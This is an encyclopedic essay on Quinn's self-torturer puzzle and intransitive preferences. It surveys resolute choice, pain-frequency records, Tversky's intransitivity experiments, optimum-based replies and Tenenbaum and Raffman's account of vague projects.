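# Quinn's self-torturer puzzle and the case for intransitive preferences

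## Quinn's self-torturer and his case for keeping the cycle

The puzzle of the self-torturer is a thought experiment by the American philosopher Warren Quinn in the theory of rational choice, which is about how people should choose given what they want and believe. It concerns a person whose preferences look reasonable one by one but run in a circle. The dominant theory of rational choice rules out such preferences. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, defended them and argued that a person who has them should sometimes act against what he prefers at the moment.

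The reprinted text of *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994) opens by describing a medical device that passes an electric current through the wearer's body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the increase in current from each setting to the next is too small to feel. A person Quinn calls the self-torturer agrees to wear a portable version, with the dial starting at 0. Each week begins with a free trial in which he may compare any settings he likes. After the trial, the dial returns to its previous setting, and he either stays there or moves up one setting and receives $10,000. He can never move back down.

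Reaching the highest setting takes a little over nineteen years and brings in $10 million. By then he is in so much pain that he would gladly give up the whole fortune to be back at 0. The pain need not be extreme at any given moment for this to be believable. White (2015) points out in *The Problem of Self-Torture* that the device will hurt him for the rest of his life, and constant pain of fairly ordinary strength can ruin a life.

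Quinn rules out weakness and addiction as explanations of the self-torturer's trouble. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, collects the passages where Quinn says that the self-torturer has the willpower to stop wherever he decides to, and that he assumes he will always act rationally. If he ends up in agony, it is because he did what seemed sensible to him each week.

### The circle

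In this literature, to prefer A to B is to rank A above B as a thing to choose, taking everything into account. Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, stresses that the self-torturer always chooses between packages of pain and money, never simply between more pain and less. His preferences are therefore among these packages.

Preferences are transitive if, for any three options, someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They are cyclic if someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. All cyclic preferences are intransitive, but someone who prefers A to B and B to C and is indifferent between A and C has intransitive preferences without a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives an example of a cycle. Jay can take a very stimulating job on low pay, a somewhat stimulating job on decent pay, or a dull job on very good pay. He prefers the first to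 the second and the second to the third, because in each case the difference in pay is too small to make him give up the more stimulating work. But he prefers the third to the first, because the difference in pay between them is large.

The self-torturer's preferences form the same kind of circle, with a thousand links. For every setting n below 1,000, he prefers stopping at n+1 to stopping at n, because the two feel alike and n+1 comes with another $10,000. If his preferences were transitive, he would have to prefer 2 to 0, because he prefers 2 to 1 and 1 to 0. He would then have to prefer 3 to 0, because he prefers 3 to 2, and so on until he preferred 1,000 to 0. But he prefers 0 to 1,000, which completes the circle.

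The theory that this offends against is what Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, call orthodox rational choice theory, and what will be called the standard theory here: any theory built on the classical axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, or on those of Leonard Savage. The axioms require transitive preferences. If a person's preferences satisfy them, one can give each outcome a number, its utility, and the person should take the option with the highest expected utility, meaning the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable they are. For the self-torturer no such numbers exist. Writing u(n) for the utility of stopping at n, one would need

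u(0) < u(1) < u(2) < … < u(1,000) < u(0),

and no number is smaller than itself.

Tenenbaum and Raffman point out that the puzzle does not reveal a contradiction in the standard theory, whose defenders can reply that the self-torturer is irrational. But this reply is hard to believe, because it is hard to see what is wrong with taking a large sum for a change one cannot feel while refusing any sum for a lifetime of agony.

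### Why Quinn leaves the preferences alone

Quinn's first reason for keeping the preferences is that most people share them. In his example, one more bite of food gives pleasure and won't make anyone look fatter, though very many bites will. A longer extract in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) adds similar connections between puffs of smoking and lung cancer, and between pleasant moments of idleness and wasted lives. Portmore notes that the pattern does not depend on self-interest. An official might prefer, for every n, ordering n citizens to cut their carbon emissions over ordering n + 1, and still prefer ordering everyone over ordering no one.

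The parallels show that the structure is ordinary and that the electric device merely isolates it. They don't show that it is rational, since someone who has been having one last cigarette for thirty years is not showing good sense. Quinn bases the case for its rationality on the content of the preferences. Each step up the dial has a plain reason in its favour (the money) and apparently none against it, and the preference for 0 over 1,000 has an equally plain reason. Defenders of the standard theory dispute the claim that no step makes any difference to the pain.

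He also describes the preferences as less tidy than a simple circle suggests. Low settings are clearly better than 0 for the self-torturer and very high ones are clearly worse. In between, no trial would let him determine a first setting that he likes less than 0. Nor could he determine a first setting at which the comparison stops having a clear answer. So he can't use the free weeks to find the edge and stop just short of it. (It would be a poor place to stop anyway. A setting barely better than 0 is presumably much worse than many he passed on the way.)

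Many theorists demand that the self-torturer adopt better preferences, partly because cyclic preferences leave a person open to a money pump, a series of trades in which he pays for something he could have kept for free. On Portmore's account of the paper, Quinn thinks this demand invites bad faith. It does not answer the original question, which was what the self-torturer should do given the preferences he has. He may also be unable to change them. And Quinn assumes an instrumental view of rationality, on which reason is "the slave of the agent's preferences" and has no role in replacing them.

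This is a good reply to anyone who merely repeats that intransitive preferences are irrational. Tenenbaum and Raffman call that the obstinate solution and find it just as unsatisfying, because it doesn't explain what is wrong with weighing money and pain as the self-torturer does. The reply is much weaker against someone who can point to a mistake in how the self-torturer formed his stepwise preferences, such as a false belief about what the next setting will do to him, because correcting a false belief is not bad faith.

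The self-torturer could also keep his cyclic preferences and simply follow them. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh has suggested, in Tenenbaum and Raffman's summary, that a person with such preferences can always pick the option he prefers of any two. If that brings him somewhere he would pay to leave, this is just what having such preferences is like. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that the self-torturer has views about the whole range of settings as well as about pairs. If he had to pick one of all 1,001 settings, he would never pick the last, which is where following his preferences between pairs takes him. Quinn agrees that the self-torturer must not go there, so Quinn needs an account of stopping earlier.

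### Resolute choice

Quinn's account is resolute choice, which means keeping to an earlier reasonable plan even when one now prefers to depart from it. In *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, Andreou (2020) reconstructs the argument for resolute choice from three premises.

1. The self-torturer's cyclic preferences are rationally permissible.
2. If he is not resolute, those preferences will foreseeably lead him to a setting that serves them worse than the one he started with.
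3. Rational choice does not foreseeably lead a person to something that serves his preferences worse than what he started with.

It follows that rationality requires him to be resolute. (Andreou herself rejects the claim about ending up worse than one started.)

Defenders of the standard theory draw a different conclusion from much of the same material. Thoma sets out their argument: people who act on cyclic preferences foreseeably end up with things that are bad by their own lights, rational people don't, and so rational people don't have cyclic preferences. The conclusion follows only if rational people always choose what they prefer. Quinn gives up that assumption and keeps the cyclic preferences. The dispute is therefore about which of the two is easier to give up, and the structure of the case gives Quinn some support. The self-torturer prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to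 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000. Since he prefers some other available setting wherever he ends up, he would be irrational whatever he did if settling for a dispreferred setting were always irrational.

The self-torturer still needs a plan worth keeping. Because his comparisons of nearby settings are unclear, Quinn has him look at a "filtered" series of settings far enough apart that he can tell which he prefers. The philosopher Erik Carlson later turned this into a rule, which White adopts. The self-torturer considers settings at regular intervals, such as 0, 50, 100 and 150. The intervals should be as small as possible while still leaving some point at which a later setting is definitely worse than an earlier one. He then plans to stop at the highest setting in the series that is better than every earlier one. For example, if 300 is better than every earlier setting in the series but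 350 is clearly worse than 200, he plans to stop at 300.

When the self-torturer reaches setting 300, he will prefer 301, as he knew from the start. Quinn's principle is that a reasonable strategy that "correctly anticipated all facts (including facts about preferences) still ...". According to White, this means the self-torturer may revise his plan only if new information comes to light. Wanting the next $10,000 is not new information, so he should keep to the plan.

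Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, calls the idea that the self-torturer could make such a plan wisely a nonstarter. Trying out a setting for a while does not teach him what it is like to live with that pain for years, or how the pain will compare with having more money than he has ever had. At 0, he cannot know whether the best place to stop is anywhere near 15, because he would have to live through much of the series to find out. If this is right, the condition in Quinn's principle (that the strategy anticipated all the facts) will hardly ever hold for a real person, who will keep learning things that release him from his plan. I don't think this refutes the principle, though. Quinn could reply that he was asking how stopping can be rational at all, and that for this purpose he may suppose a self-torturer who knows how the later settings will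 affect him.

Michael Bratman, a philosopher of intention and planning, gives a different reason for keeping the plan. His essay "Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention" adds a no-regret condition. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the condition is that at plan's end you would be glad to have stuck with your resolution and would regret not having done so. The notes contrast this with a cruder view on which the agent keeps the ranking of options he had when he formed the resolution. That view makes the agent too much like a machine locked into its program, whereas Bratman's leaves the self-torturer something to judge when the time comes to act.

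Suppose the self-torturer planned to stop at 25 and has reached it. Bratman thinks he may reasonably expect to continue to 1,000 if he drops the plan, since the decision to stop at 25 was "his best shot at playing the game without going all the way". He would regret that, so he should stop. Quinn thinks he should keep to the plan because nothing unforeseen has happened, whereas Bratman's reason is what would probably follow from abandoning it. Budolfson sees an advantage in Bratman's view, since a self-torturer who finds the pain easier to live with than he feared can raise his stopping point without expecting to regret it.

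### Stopping at 26

Tenenbaum and Raffman test both views with one small change to the story. The self-torturer plans to stop at 25, but when he gets there he decides to go one step further, takes the money, and stops for good at 26. He is $10,000 richer than he planned to be, he can't feel any difference from the pain at 25, and he still much prefers his situation to being at 0. On a plan-based view he has apparently acted irrationally, but it is hard to see what was irrational about his choice.

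Bratman's answer depends on the self-torturer sliding to 1,000, and Tenenbaum and Raffman see no reason for a rational person to expect that. Some settings above 25 are acceptable and the last one plainly isn't, so a rational self-torturer has good grounds to think he will stop somewhere in between. Some people may be able to stop only at a point they fixed in advance, and they should stick to their plans, but this limitation is a fact about their psychology. It also doesn't help to call the self-torturer lucky if he stops at 26, because he knows what each choice will bring and controls where he stops.

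A defender of plans could answer that whatever reason the self-torturer has to stop at 26, he already had at 25, and if it wasn't good enough then, it's unclear why it would be good enough a week later. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that this assumes a series of choices can be irrational only if some particular choice in it is, which they deny. They give the example of someone who takes a break from an important memo to surf the web. One more second never ruins the memo, and people in this position usually stop in time without planning which second to stop at.

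The objection seems to me decisive against Bratman's forecast.

It is less clearly decisive against Quinn, who never relied on a forecast. He can say that the man at 26 did well but reasoned badly, because the reasoning he used to move from 25 to 26 would apply equally at 26 and at every later setting. But Quinn can't point to anything the man has lost.

Portmore grants that advancing is always better in terms of the self-torturer's preferences, but denies that the self-torturer always ought to advance. He argues that nobody ought to do something they can do only by responding inappropriately to their reasons. Someone who has resolved to stop at 50 can reach 51 only by accident or by reconsidering his resolution because of the temptation he made it to resist.

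### Someone with no plan

White's criticism applies to all of these answers. He argues that an adequate solution must explain why going to 1,000 is irrational for anyone who has the self-torturer's preferences and knows the facts. A self-torturer who never makes a plan might expect to stop before the pain gets too bad, take the money every week, and finish at 1,000, wishing he had never started. He would have broken no rule about revising intentions, because he had formed none, but surely he would still have gone wrong somewhere.

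The self-torturer's failure to plan is a natural explanation of where he went wrong, but it can't account for what is disturbing about his case. White describes a second man who also doesn't plan but stops at a reasonable point, just as he expected to. If failing to plan is a fault, both men share it, yet only the self-torturer continues past a reasonable stopping point.

White's own proposal is that the self-torturer may take a step only if it could have been part of a plan that would have been reasonable for him to adopt at the outset, whether or not he adopted one. If 300 is the highest setting that he prefers to every lower one, he may go from 299 to 300 but not from 300 to 301. The extra money at 301 is not worth the extra pain compared with some earlier setting where he could have stopped. The proposal therefore rules out drifting to 1,000 without a plan.

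Holding people to plans they never made might seem arbitrary, and White admits that nobody needs to consult a plan when deciding whether to walk the dog before making coffee. He therefore applies the rule only when a person could have planned for the whole period, knew or should have known that some of the available plans would be unreasonable, and has since encountered nothing relevant that he could not have foreseen. The self-torturer fits these conditions unusually well.

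White's rule also covers the man who planned to stop at 25 and stopped at 26. He did nothing wrong if a plan to stop at 26 would have been reasonable too. But the same question arises at 300, where a man who takes one more step and stops for good has another $10,000 and pain that he can't tell apart from what he had. White can correctly reply that 301 is worse than some earlier setting, say 200, but the self-torturer can no longer go back to 200, and he prefers 301 to 300, the only other setting open to him that week. White accepts that he has this preference, as Quinn does, and thinks that anyone who denies it is denying that there is a puzzle to solve.

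## When the pain at each setting is recorded

In *Self torture and group beneficence*, Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997) reject the stepwise preferences that Quinn and White accept. They think some steps make the pain worse even if the self-torturer can't feel the change, and that someone who knows this should not want the next $10,000 at every setting.

In the variant of the story that Tenenbaum and Raffman use, the self-torturer has a trial period in which he tries the settings many times in different orders. Each time he describes what he feels as "not painful", "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on. At the end he gets a report of how often he used each description at each setting.

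At least two neighbouring settings must have different frequencies in this report. If all neighbours had the same frequencies, 0 would have the same frequencies as 1, 1 the same as 2, and so on up the dial, so 0 would have the same frequencies as 1,000. But he calls 0 "not painful" every time and never says that of 1,000. The proof works because having the same frequencies is transitive. Feeling the same isn't transitive, because 0 can feel like 1, and 1 like 2, when 0 and 2 feel different.

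The self-torturer's reports may differ only slightly from one setting to the next. At one setting he might say "slightly painful" 96.3 percent of the time and "moderately painful" 3.7 percent, and at the next setting 96 percent and 4 percent. Arntzenius and McCarthy argue that he would be unreasonable not to treat this as evidence that the second setting hurts more.

If the levels of pain can have numbers, it also follows that some step makes things worse and not merely different. Write p(n) for the expected pain at setting n, which is the average of the levels weighted by how often he feels each. Then

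[p(1) − p(0)] + [p(2) − p(1)] + … + [p(1,000) − p(999)] = p(1,000) − p(0),

because everything in between cancels. The right-hand side is large, so at least one bracket on the left must be positive. On average, a bracket contains a thousandth of the whole agony.

Quinn anticipated part of this. A person can sometimes tell apart two settings that feel alike by comparing each with a third, and Quinn wanted steps too small to detect even that way. Tenenbaum and Raffman, who otherwise agree with him, show that such steps are impossible. If no third setting ever separates two neighbours, then whatever feels like 1 also feels like 2. Since 0 feels like 1, it also feels like 2, and by the same reasoning like 3 and eventually like 1,000.

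### Alike side by side

Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, explain how this can be true even though no two neighbouring settings ever feel different in the self-torturer's free trials. How much a current hurts may depend on the current just before it. In their example, a self-torturer who goes straight from 0 to 750 reports "great pain" 51 percent of the time and "very great pain" 49 percent. If he goes straight from 0 to 751, the percentages swap. But if he only switches back and forth between 750 and 751, he gives each description half the time at both settings. So he can't tell the two settings apart when he compares them alone, but they may still feel different when he goes through the whole series in order.

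Memory could have a similar effect if the self-torturer always remembers the first of two similar pains as just like the second. He also doesn't need unusually fine senses for some small step to matter. A meter that shows only whole kilovolts doesn't register most small increases, but if someone turns up the voltage gradually, one small increase will change the display from 0 to 1.

Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the frequencies may not measure what the self-torturer cares about. He might care only about how he feels right now, and he may not feel a difference between two settings now even if he would describe them differently at other times. But that is an odd concern when the device will stay on him for life. If the frequencies show how he will spend his time, a rise from 3.7 to 4 percent means about one more day of moderate pain a year. He may well think $10,000 is worth that, but he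 can't say that he gives up nothing for the money.

Arntzenius and McCarthy apply their answer to moral puzzles about tiny harms spread over many people, such as Derek Parfit's Harmless Torturers, which Sanchez quotes. Each of a thousand torturers presses a button that turns up the current on each of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. All the victims end up in severe pain, yet each torturer can say that he made nobody's pain perceptibly worse. The calculation above applies here too. On average, each press adds a thousandth of the agony to each of a thousand victims, which is as much expected pain as torturing one person outright.

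### When each step hurts a little

Carlson put forward another version of the puzzle, which the frequencies alone can't resolve. The self-torturer accepts that a step may add some pain, but he thinks the added pain is always too small to outweigh $10,000. Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, defends the standard theory but agrees that the puzzle doesn't need imperceptible steps. Someone could reasonably accept even a noticeable lifelong pain for $10,000.

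Voorhoeve and Binmore think the self-torturer compares settings by a shortcut called similarity-based choice. A person who uses it first checks whether one option is better in every respect. If neither is, he looks for a respect in which they are nearly alike, ignores it, and decides by the other. He uses some further rule only if this fails. For example, settings 10 and 11 might come with $100,000 and $110,000, and with an 18 and a 19 percent chance of slight discomfort at any given time. The chances look nearly the same to him, so he ignores them and prefers setting 11 for the money. He never asks whether the extra $10,000 makes up for the extra pain. When he compares setting 0 with setting 1,000, the pain he ignored at each step has added up to a large difference, and it decides his preference.

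Experimental evidence for such cycles goes back to Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Tversky offered Harvard students choices between pairs of gambles from a set of five. The first paid $5.00 with a probability of 7/24. Each later one paid 25 cents less but raised the probability by 1/24, ending with $4.00 at 11/24. He showed the probabilities only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences hard to judge. From 18 students, he selected the 8 whose choices in a first session fitted the shortcut and tested them over five weeks. Six of the 8 had intransitive preferences, if a student is taken to prefer whichever gamble they chose more than half the time. One of them chose the higher-paying of any two neighbouring gambles at least three quarters of the time, but chose the last gamble over the first 85 percent of the time.

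In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants with different scores for intellect, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky again selected the students who seemed to use the shortcut, 15 of 36, and about 31 percent of their choices among three applicants were intransitive. Because he selected his subjects both times, these numbers don't measure how common the pattern is.

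Later researchers disputed whether the cycles were real. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) reexamined data from Tversky's study and more than 20 others. They found that many of the results fit preferences that are transitive at every moment but change over time. In their example, a professor always chooses the nearest of three meeting places but teaches in a different building each day. Over a term she can choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time, without ever having a cyclic preference.

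Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used response times to separate real preference cycles from noise. People tend to decide slowly when they are nearly indifferent, which is also when a random error is most likely to reverse their choice, so error is an unlikely explanation for a cycle in which every choice was quick. They applied a more exact version of this idea to two earlier experiments and concluded that a substantial share of the cycles were genuine. In the most common kind, people accepted a series of small tradeoffs one at a time and then undid them in a single large one, which is very close to the self-torturer's pattern.

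So some people do seem to have such preferences, but this doesn't settle whether they are making a mistake. Voorhoeve and Binmore write that Tversky's subjects typically thought they had made one. Tversky reports only one subject who thought so. That subject said "I must have made a mistake somewhere" but called the shortcut reasonable once he heard it explained.

Voorhoeve and Binmore themselves object to the stepwise preferences because those preferences lead the self-torturer to a bad end, and because he would rank the settings differently if someone put the same problem to him in another way. They propose that he compare distant settings with a fixed baseline. He asks what sum of money, received at 0, would be exactly as good for him as moving to a given setting. If the answer for 11 is $60,000, but he would pay up to $50,000 to stay at 0 rather than move to 749, then 11 is better than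 749. He considers the settings in an order that keeps consecutive ones far apart, and uses a different baseline for settings close to 0, so that he never compares two similar pains and treats them as equal.

This method gives every setting a number, so it can't produce a cycle. The absence of a cycle is therefore no evidence that the results reflect what he really prefers. For this reason, Voorhoeve and Binmore have him repeat the exercise from another baseline, such as 1,000, and compare some distant settings directly. Where the answers conflict, he has to decide which he trusts more.

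Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that there is an error to correct. They argue that people usually give up a bias once they see what it does, but someone who understands the self-torturer's trouble still doesn't know which preference to change. This is not strong evidence, since an illusion can persist after someone understands it. Their better objection is that a shortcut can go wrong only if it is meant to find something out, and the self-torturer's preferences are supposed to settle which tradeoffs are acceptable to him, not to estimate which ones are. Voorhoeve and Binmore can answer that someone who ignores the pain at each step is leaving out something he cares about. But that answer doesn't apply to a self-torturer who weighs the extra pain every time and still thinks $10,000 is worth it, because he hasn't used the shortcut.

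### The best place to stop

On the standard theory, a self-torturer who weighs the pain will eventually find a step that isn't worth taking. In Budolfson's simple account of why, each step adds the same amount of badness through pain, while each further $10,000 is worth a little less to the self-torturer than the one before. The money gained from a step is at first worth more than the added pain, but later it is worth less. The optimum is the last setting before this change.

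Here is an invented example. Let the value of stopping at setting n be

value = 100√n − 4n,

where 100√n is the value of the money and 4n is the badness of the pain.

| Setting | Value of the money | Badness of the pain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
| 156 | 1,249 | 624 | 625 |
| 225 | 1,500 | 900 | 600 |
| 500 | 2,236 | 2,000 | 236 |
| 625 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 |
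| 1,000 | 3,162 | 4,000 | −838 |

The total peaks at 156 and is back to zero at 625. Past 625, the self-torturer would have done better never to start. The step from 500 to 501 brings him 2.2 of benefit and 4 of harm, so on the standard theory he should refuse it. Yet no single step beyond the peak does much harm, and going from 156 to 157 leaves him only about 0.003 worse off. It is easy to see how someone could wrongly judge each of these steps worthwhile.

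In Elson's model, each payment is worth the same, and the peak arises because the pain gets worse faster and faster. The self-torturer's preferences don't have to be as exact as a formula. Elson compares his situation to the paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap, but this can't be true every time, because a few grains are not a heap. We may be unable to know which grain makes the difference, or there may be no definite fact about it. Elson thinks the claim that one more step is always worth $10,000 is false in the same way, even if nobody can say which step is the exception.

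Budolfson points out that economists reason like this about pollution. Some pollution is worth accepting for what people produce along with it, but at some level another unit does more harm than good for the first time, and regulators set a pollution tax to aim for that level. The self-torturer's problem would be the same if a pollutant that starts as a slight irritation and becomes excruciating replaced the electric device. The comparison makes the optimum look much less like something invented to save a theory. But it won't persuade someone who shares Quinn's view, because the economist assumes that each level of pollution has an overall value, and Quinn denies that the self-torturer's preferences give each setting such a value.

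Even if there is an optimum, the self-torturer could hardly find it. Budolfson doubts that the self-torturer could pick a good stopping point while at 0, and says he won't recognise the optimum when he reaches it either. Budolfson advises him to keep going until he can tell that he has passed it, and then stop. This works well enough in the invented example. A self-torturer who needs two years after the peak to notice will stop at 260, where the total is still about 572. But because he can't go back down, the advice would work badly if the pain became much worse soon after the peak or if its effects took many years to show. In either case he should stop while he is still unsure.

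Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the experimenters could offer more money. If he stops because each $10,000 is worth less than the last, larger payments would make that decline very slow. He might then reach a setting he would give back all the money to escape, even though every payment up to that point was worth taking. On the standard theory this can't happen, because the total starts at zero and can't fall below zero unless some step has lowered it. If the payments grew so that each was worth 5 and each step still added 4 in pain, every step would be worth taking, but the total at setting 1,000 would be 1,000 and he would have nothing to regret. *Irrational Increments for the Self-Torturer* (2016), a philosophy blog post, makes the same argument with averages. If a hundred steps together are not worth the money, then on average the pain of a step outweighs the payment, so at least one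 step isn't worth it.

Tenenbaum and Raffman assume that no sum of money would make up for the worst settings. On the standard theory, all the money in the world would then have a limited value to the self-torturer, and the pain at those settings would outweigh it, so no schedule of payments, however large, could make every step on the way there worthwhile. Their reply shows that the falling value of $10,000 payments does not by itself guarantee an optimum, but it doesn't show how every step could be worth taking when the whole series is not, unless one already accepts, with Quinn, that the values of the steps need not add up.

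### The smoker

Their other counterexample keeps the sums but has no tipping point. Many people think that no amount of pleasure from smoking is worth lung cancer, but would always rather smoke the next cigarette than not. Tenenbaum and Raffman assume, for the sake of argument, that each cigarette carries the same small chance of causing cancer, whatever the person has smoked before, rather than damaging the lungs little by little. If that chance were 1 in 50,000, someone who smoked 20 a day for thirty years would have about a 99 percent chance of cancer.

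On the standard theory, a cigarette is worth smoking if its pleasure, b, is greater than pC, where p is the chance that one cigarette causes cancer and C is the badness of cancer. If the pleasure stays the same and the smoker's preferences are stable, this comparison is the same for every cigarette. So unless b and pC are equal, she should either smoke every cigarette she is offered or never smoke. If anything, the case for stopping gets weaker with time, because she may already have the cancer that another cigarette would risk. Tenenbaum and Raffman find this hard to believe. They think a person can surely enjoy a few cigarettes and then quit to avoid endangering her life too much. They make the same point about a parent who skips the child's car seat on one short trip and a driver who speeds slightly to get to a meeting.

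Defenders of the standard theory can reply that if a lifetime of smoking isn't worth it, neither is the first cigarette. If each cigarette has a chance p of causing cancer, the chance of getting cancer from N cigarettes is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is never more than Np. If each also gives pleasure b, and smoking all N isn't worth it, then the total pleasure, Nb, is less than the chance of cancer times its badness, C, and so less than NpC. Dividing by N gives b < pC. On this view, the woman who smokes ten and quits has made ten mistakes, though each may be very small.

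This is consistent, but it is harsh on the smoker, and Arntzenius and McCarthy's records don't support it. The records can show the self-torturer that one setting hurts more than the last, but the smoker's tenth cigarette is exactly as dangerous as her first, so there is no hidden difference for her to discover. Tenenbaum and Raffman allow that one could accept the records as an answer for the self-torturer and look for a different one for the smoker, but they would prefer a single explanation of both. They also think the standard theory is too harsh on the self-torturer, since it implies that he should turn down the money at some settings even if he would never get another offer.

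## When the same offer is made only once

Tenenbaum and Raffman support this complaint with the case of Barry, who has the self-torturer's preferences and chronic back pain. His back now hurts as much as the device would at a setting where he ought to stop. Researchers testing a drug offer him $100,000 to take one injection. The drug will do nothing for him, and the injection will make his back worse by an amount too small to feel. Barry knows that many injections would leave him in agony and that he would then return all the money to undo them, but he can trust the researchers to give him only one. Tenenbaum and Raffman think that he may accept, and arguably must.

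They also describe an amnesiac self-torturer. He faces the same choices as the original, but each time he has forgotten the earlier ones, believes with good reason that his pain comes from an accident, and has no reason to expect another offer. He may end up in agony, but given what he believed, he chose sensibly at every step. The ordinary self-torturer seems irrational if he ends up in the same agony, even though both men had the same options with the same outcomes. It is puzzling that knowing how he got to a setting should matter, and that further offers, which he will be free to refuse, should give him a reason to refuse this one.

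These cases lead Tenenbaum and Raffman to a condition that any solution must meet, which they call Non-Segmentation. Under this condition, the self-torturer must stop before the last setting when he faces the whole series, but he may (and perhaps must) take any single step if it is the only one he is offered.

A theory that judges each step only by its outcome can't meet this condition. Let u(n) be the value of stopping at n, and suppose it depends only on the money and the pain there. If he may take every step on its own, then u(n+1) is never less than u(n), so

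u(0) ≤ u(1) ≤ u(2) ≤ … ≤ u(1,000).

No setting is then better than the last one, and he has no reason to stop before it.

A defender of the standard theory could say that the value of a setting depends on which offers come with it. Some options are bad to have, such as the chance to earn a million dollars by betraying one's best friend. Tenenbaum and Raffman accept this, but they see no reason to think the self-torturer, who cares only about money and pain, is in such a situation.

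### The book and the newspaper

Tenenbaum and Raffman's solution starts from ordinary undertakings such as writing a book. A book takes many short stretches of work, none of which is necessary on its own. Because each stretch matters so little, the writer would often prefer to do something else. If she always acted on that preference, she would never finish, and she would much rather put in the work than have no book. They call such an undertaking a vague project.

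A vague aim isn't enough to create the puzzle. Someone might want to give a hair-growth product to every bald person in the world by pressing a button. "Bald" is vague, but a single act would achieve the aim. Having many occasions to act isn't enough either. Someone who wants to buy milk and passes seven shops on the way home can skip any of the first six, but she must then stop at the seventh. The writer, by contrast, never reaches a point where she has to type or else fail to finish the book.

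The only principle of rationality they need is that a person with an end must take the means she believes necessary for it. To finish a book, a writer must write enough over the whole period, so the principle applies to that period and not to any particular moment. But she could never meet this requirement if she always had to do what she preferred at the moment, so she must also have permission to act against those preferences. On a Sunday afternoon, she may put down the newspaper and write even though she would rather read another article and doing so would not ruin the book. These permissions have limits, so she may not go on typing while someone she loves is in a burning building.

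So someone who never finishes a book can have acted irrationally over several years without doing anything irrational on any one afternoon. Tenenbaum and Raffman call this top-down irrationality. They contrast it with the decision theorist Paul Weirich's view that one should swim the English Channel only if starting, continuing at each moment and finishing are each the best thing to do at the time.

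The self-torturer has two vague projects, making enough money and living a life fairly free of pain. To limit his pain, he may refuse any offer, whatever he prefers at that moment, but he must not stop before he has made enough money. He is rational if he stops at a point that is acceptable for both projects. The man who planned to stop at 25 and stopped at 26 did nothing wrong, but one who drifts to 1,000 without a plan fails the requirement on the whole period, even though no single step was irrational.

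Barry, by contrast, expects no further offers, and one injection won't ruin a fairly pain-free life, so his project of living such a life doesn't make it permissible to refuse. He should take the $100,000, even if he is already rich enough. If laboratories all over his university were running similar experiments, he would be in something like a series of offers and could decline.

The original story doesn't mention projects, so one might object that Tenenbaum and Raffman have added them. They answer that the self-torturer's preferences seem reasonable only because most people recognise in them a commitment to a life without much pain, which they wouldn't give up for any amount of money.

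The solution leaves him a lot of freedom. If $200,000 is enough for him, he is fully rational to stop at 20, even if he would have liked 150 far better. Tenenbaum and Raffman accept this result. They don't think a writer has failed just because she could have written a slightly better book, and they deny that vague projects have an optimum. They also don't offer a way to weigh one project against another. A man who wants as much money as possible and a life with no pain at all must revise at least one of these aims once he learns about the device, but instrumental reasoning may not settle which.

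### The shepherd's cairn

Because it involves vague boundaries, the puzzle may seem to be just the paradox of the heap. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that besides looking for the point where bearable pain becomes unbearable, the self-torturer must decide at each step whether a little more pain is worth the payment. They think this comparison is the source of the puzzle. Elson objects that even if the reply works for the self-torturer, it doesn't extend to most vague projects. Someone writing a book, for example, does have to ask where the line between unacceptable and acceptable books falls.

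Elson takes his main example from Richard Tuck, a historian of political thought. A shepherd wants to build a cairn before nightfall, a pile of stones to guide him in the hills. One stone never seems to make the difference between a cairn and a few stones, so he always seems to have a reason to put off fetching the next one, and he never starts.

Elson first puts numbers on the story. A cairn takes 15 stones and is worth 200 units of value to the shepherd. Each stone takes half an hour to move and makes him miss an episode of his favourite television show, a loss of 4 units. If he has ten hours, he should watch television for two and a half and then build the cairn, for a net gain of 200 − 60 = 140 units. Waiting is better during those first two and a half hours, but after that, another half-hour of television would leave him too little time to finish the cairn. By doing what is best at each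 moment, he builds it on time.

In the original story, too, waiting at some point makes him lose the cairn, but that point is indeterminate or impossible to know. As with grains and heaps, it is false that one stone never makes a difference. So it is also false that a shepherd who always does what is best will never start.

Elson treats the self-torturer's comparisons in the same way, and advises him to pick any setting in the vague border region between the steps that are clearly worth taking and those that clearly aren't. It is indeterminate whether a setting in that region is the best one, but any setting outside it definitely isn't.

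This is a good answer to the claim that vague projects in general refute the standard theory. It is less effective against Barry's case, because Elson assumes that each setting has a total value, equal to the worth of the money minus the badness of the pain. On that assumption, if Barry's back already hurts more than it would anywhere in the border region, he should turn down $100,000 to avoid a change he can't feel. Someone who finds this unbelievable can reject the assumption and still accept everything Elson says about heaps.

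Elson also notices a difference between the shepherd and the self-torturer that causes trouble for Tenenbaum and Raffman. The shepherd either gets his cairn or he doesn't, and once it is too late to build one he may as well watch television. But a self-torturer who has gone too far should obviously not take the rest of the money on the grounds that his life is ruined anyway. Tenenbaum and Raffman hold that a project gives no permissions once a person can no longer achieve it. If a dying author has written only a few pages and has no hope of finishing, her book does not give her permission to spend her last hours on it. Similarly, if a life fairly free of pain is already out of reach at setting 700, the self-torturer seems to lose his permission to stop when he needs it most. He could adopt a more modest aim, such as avoiding the very worst pain, and a still more modest one when that fails.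 But a series of such aims looks very much like a simple interest in having less pain.

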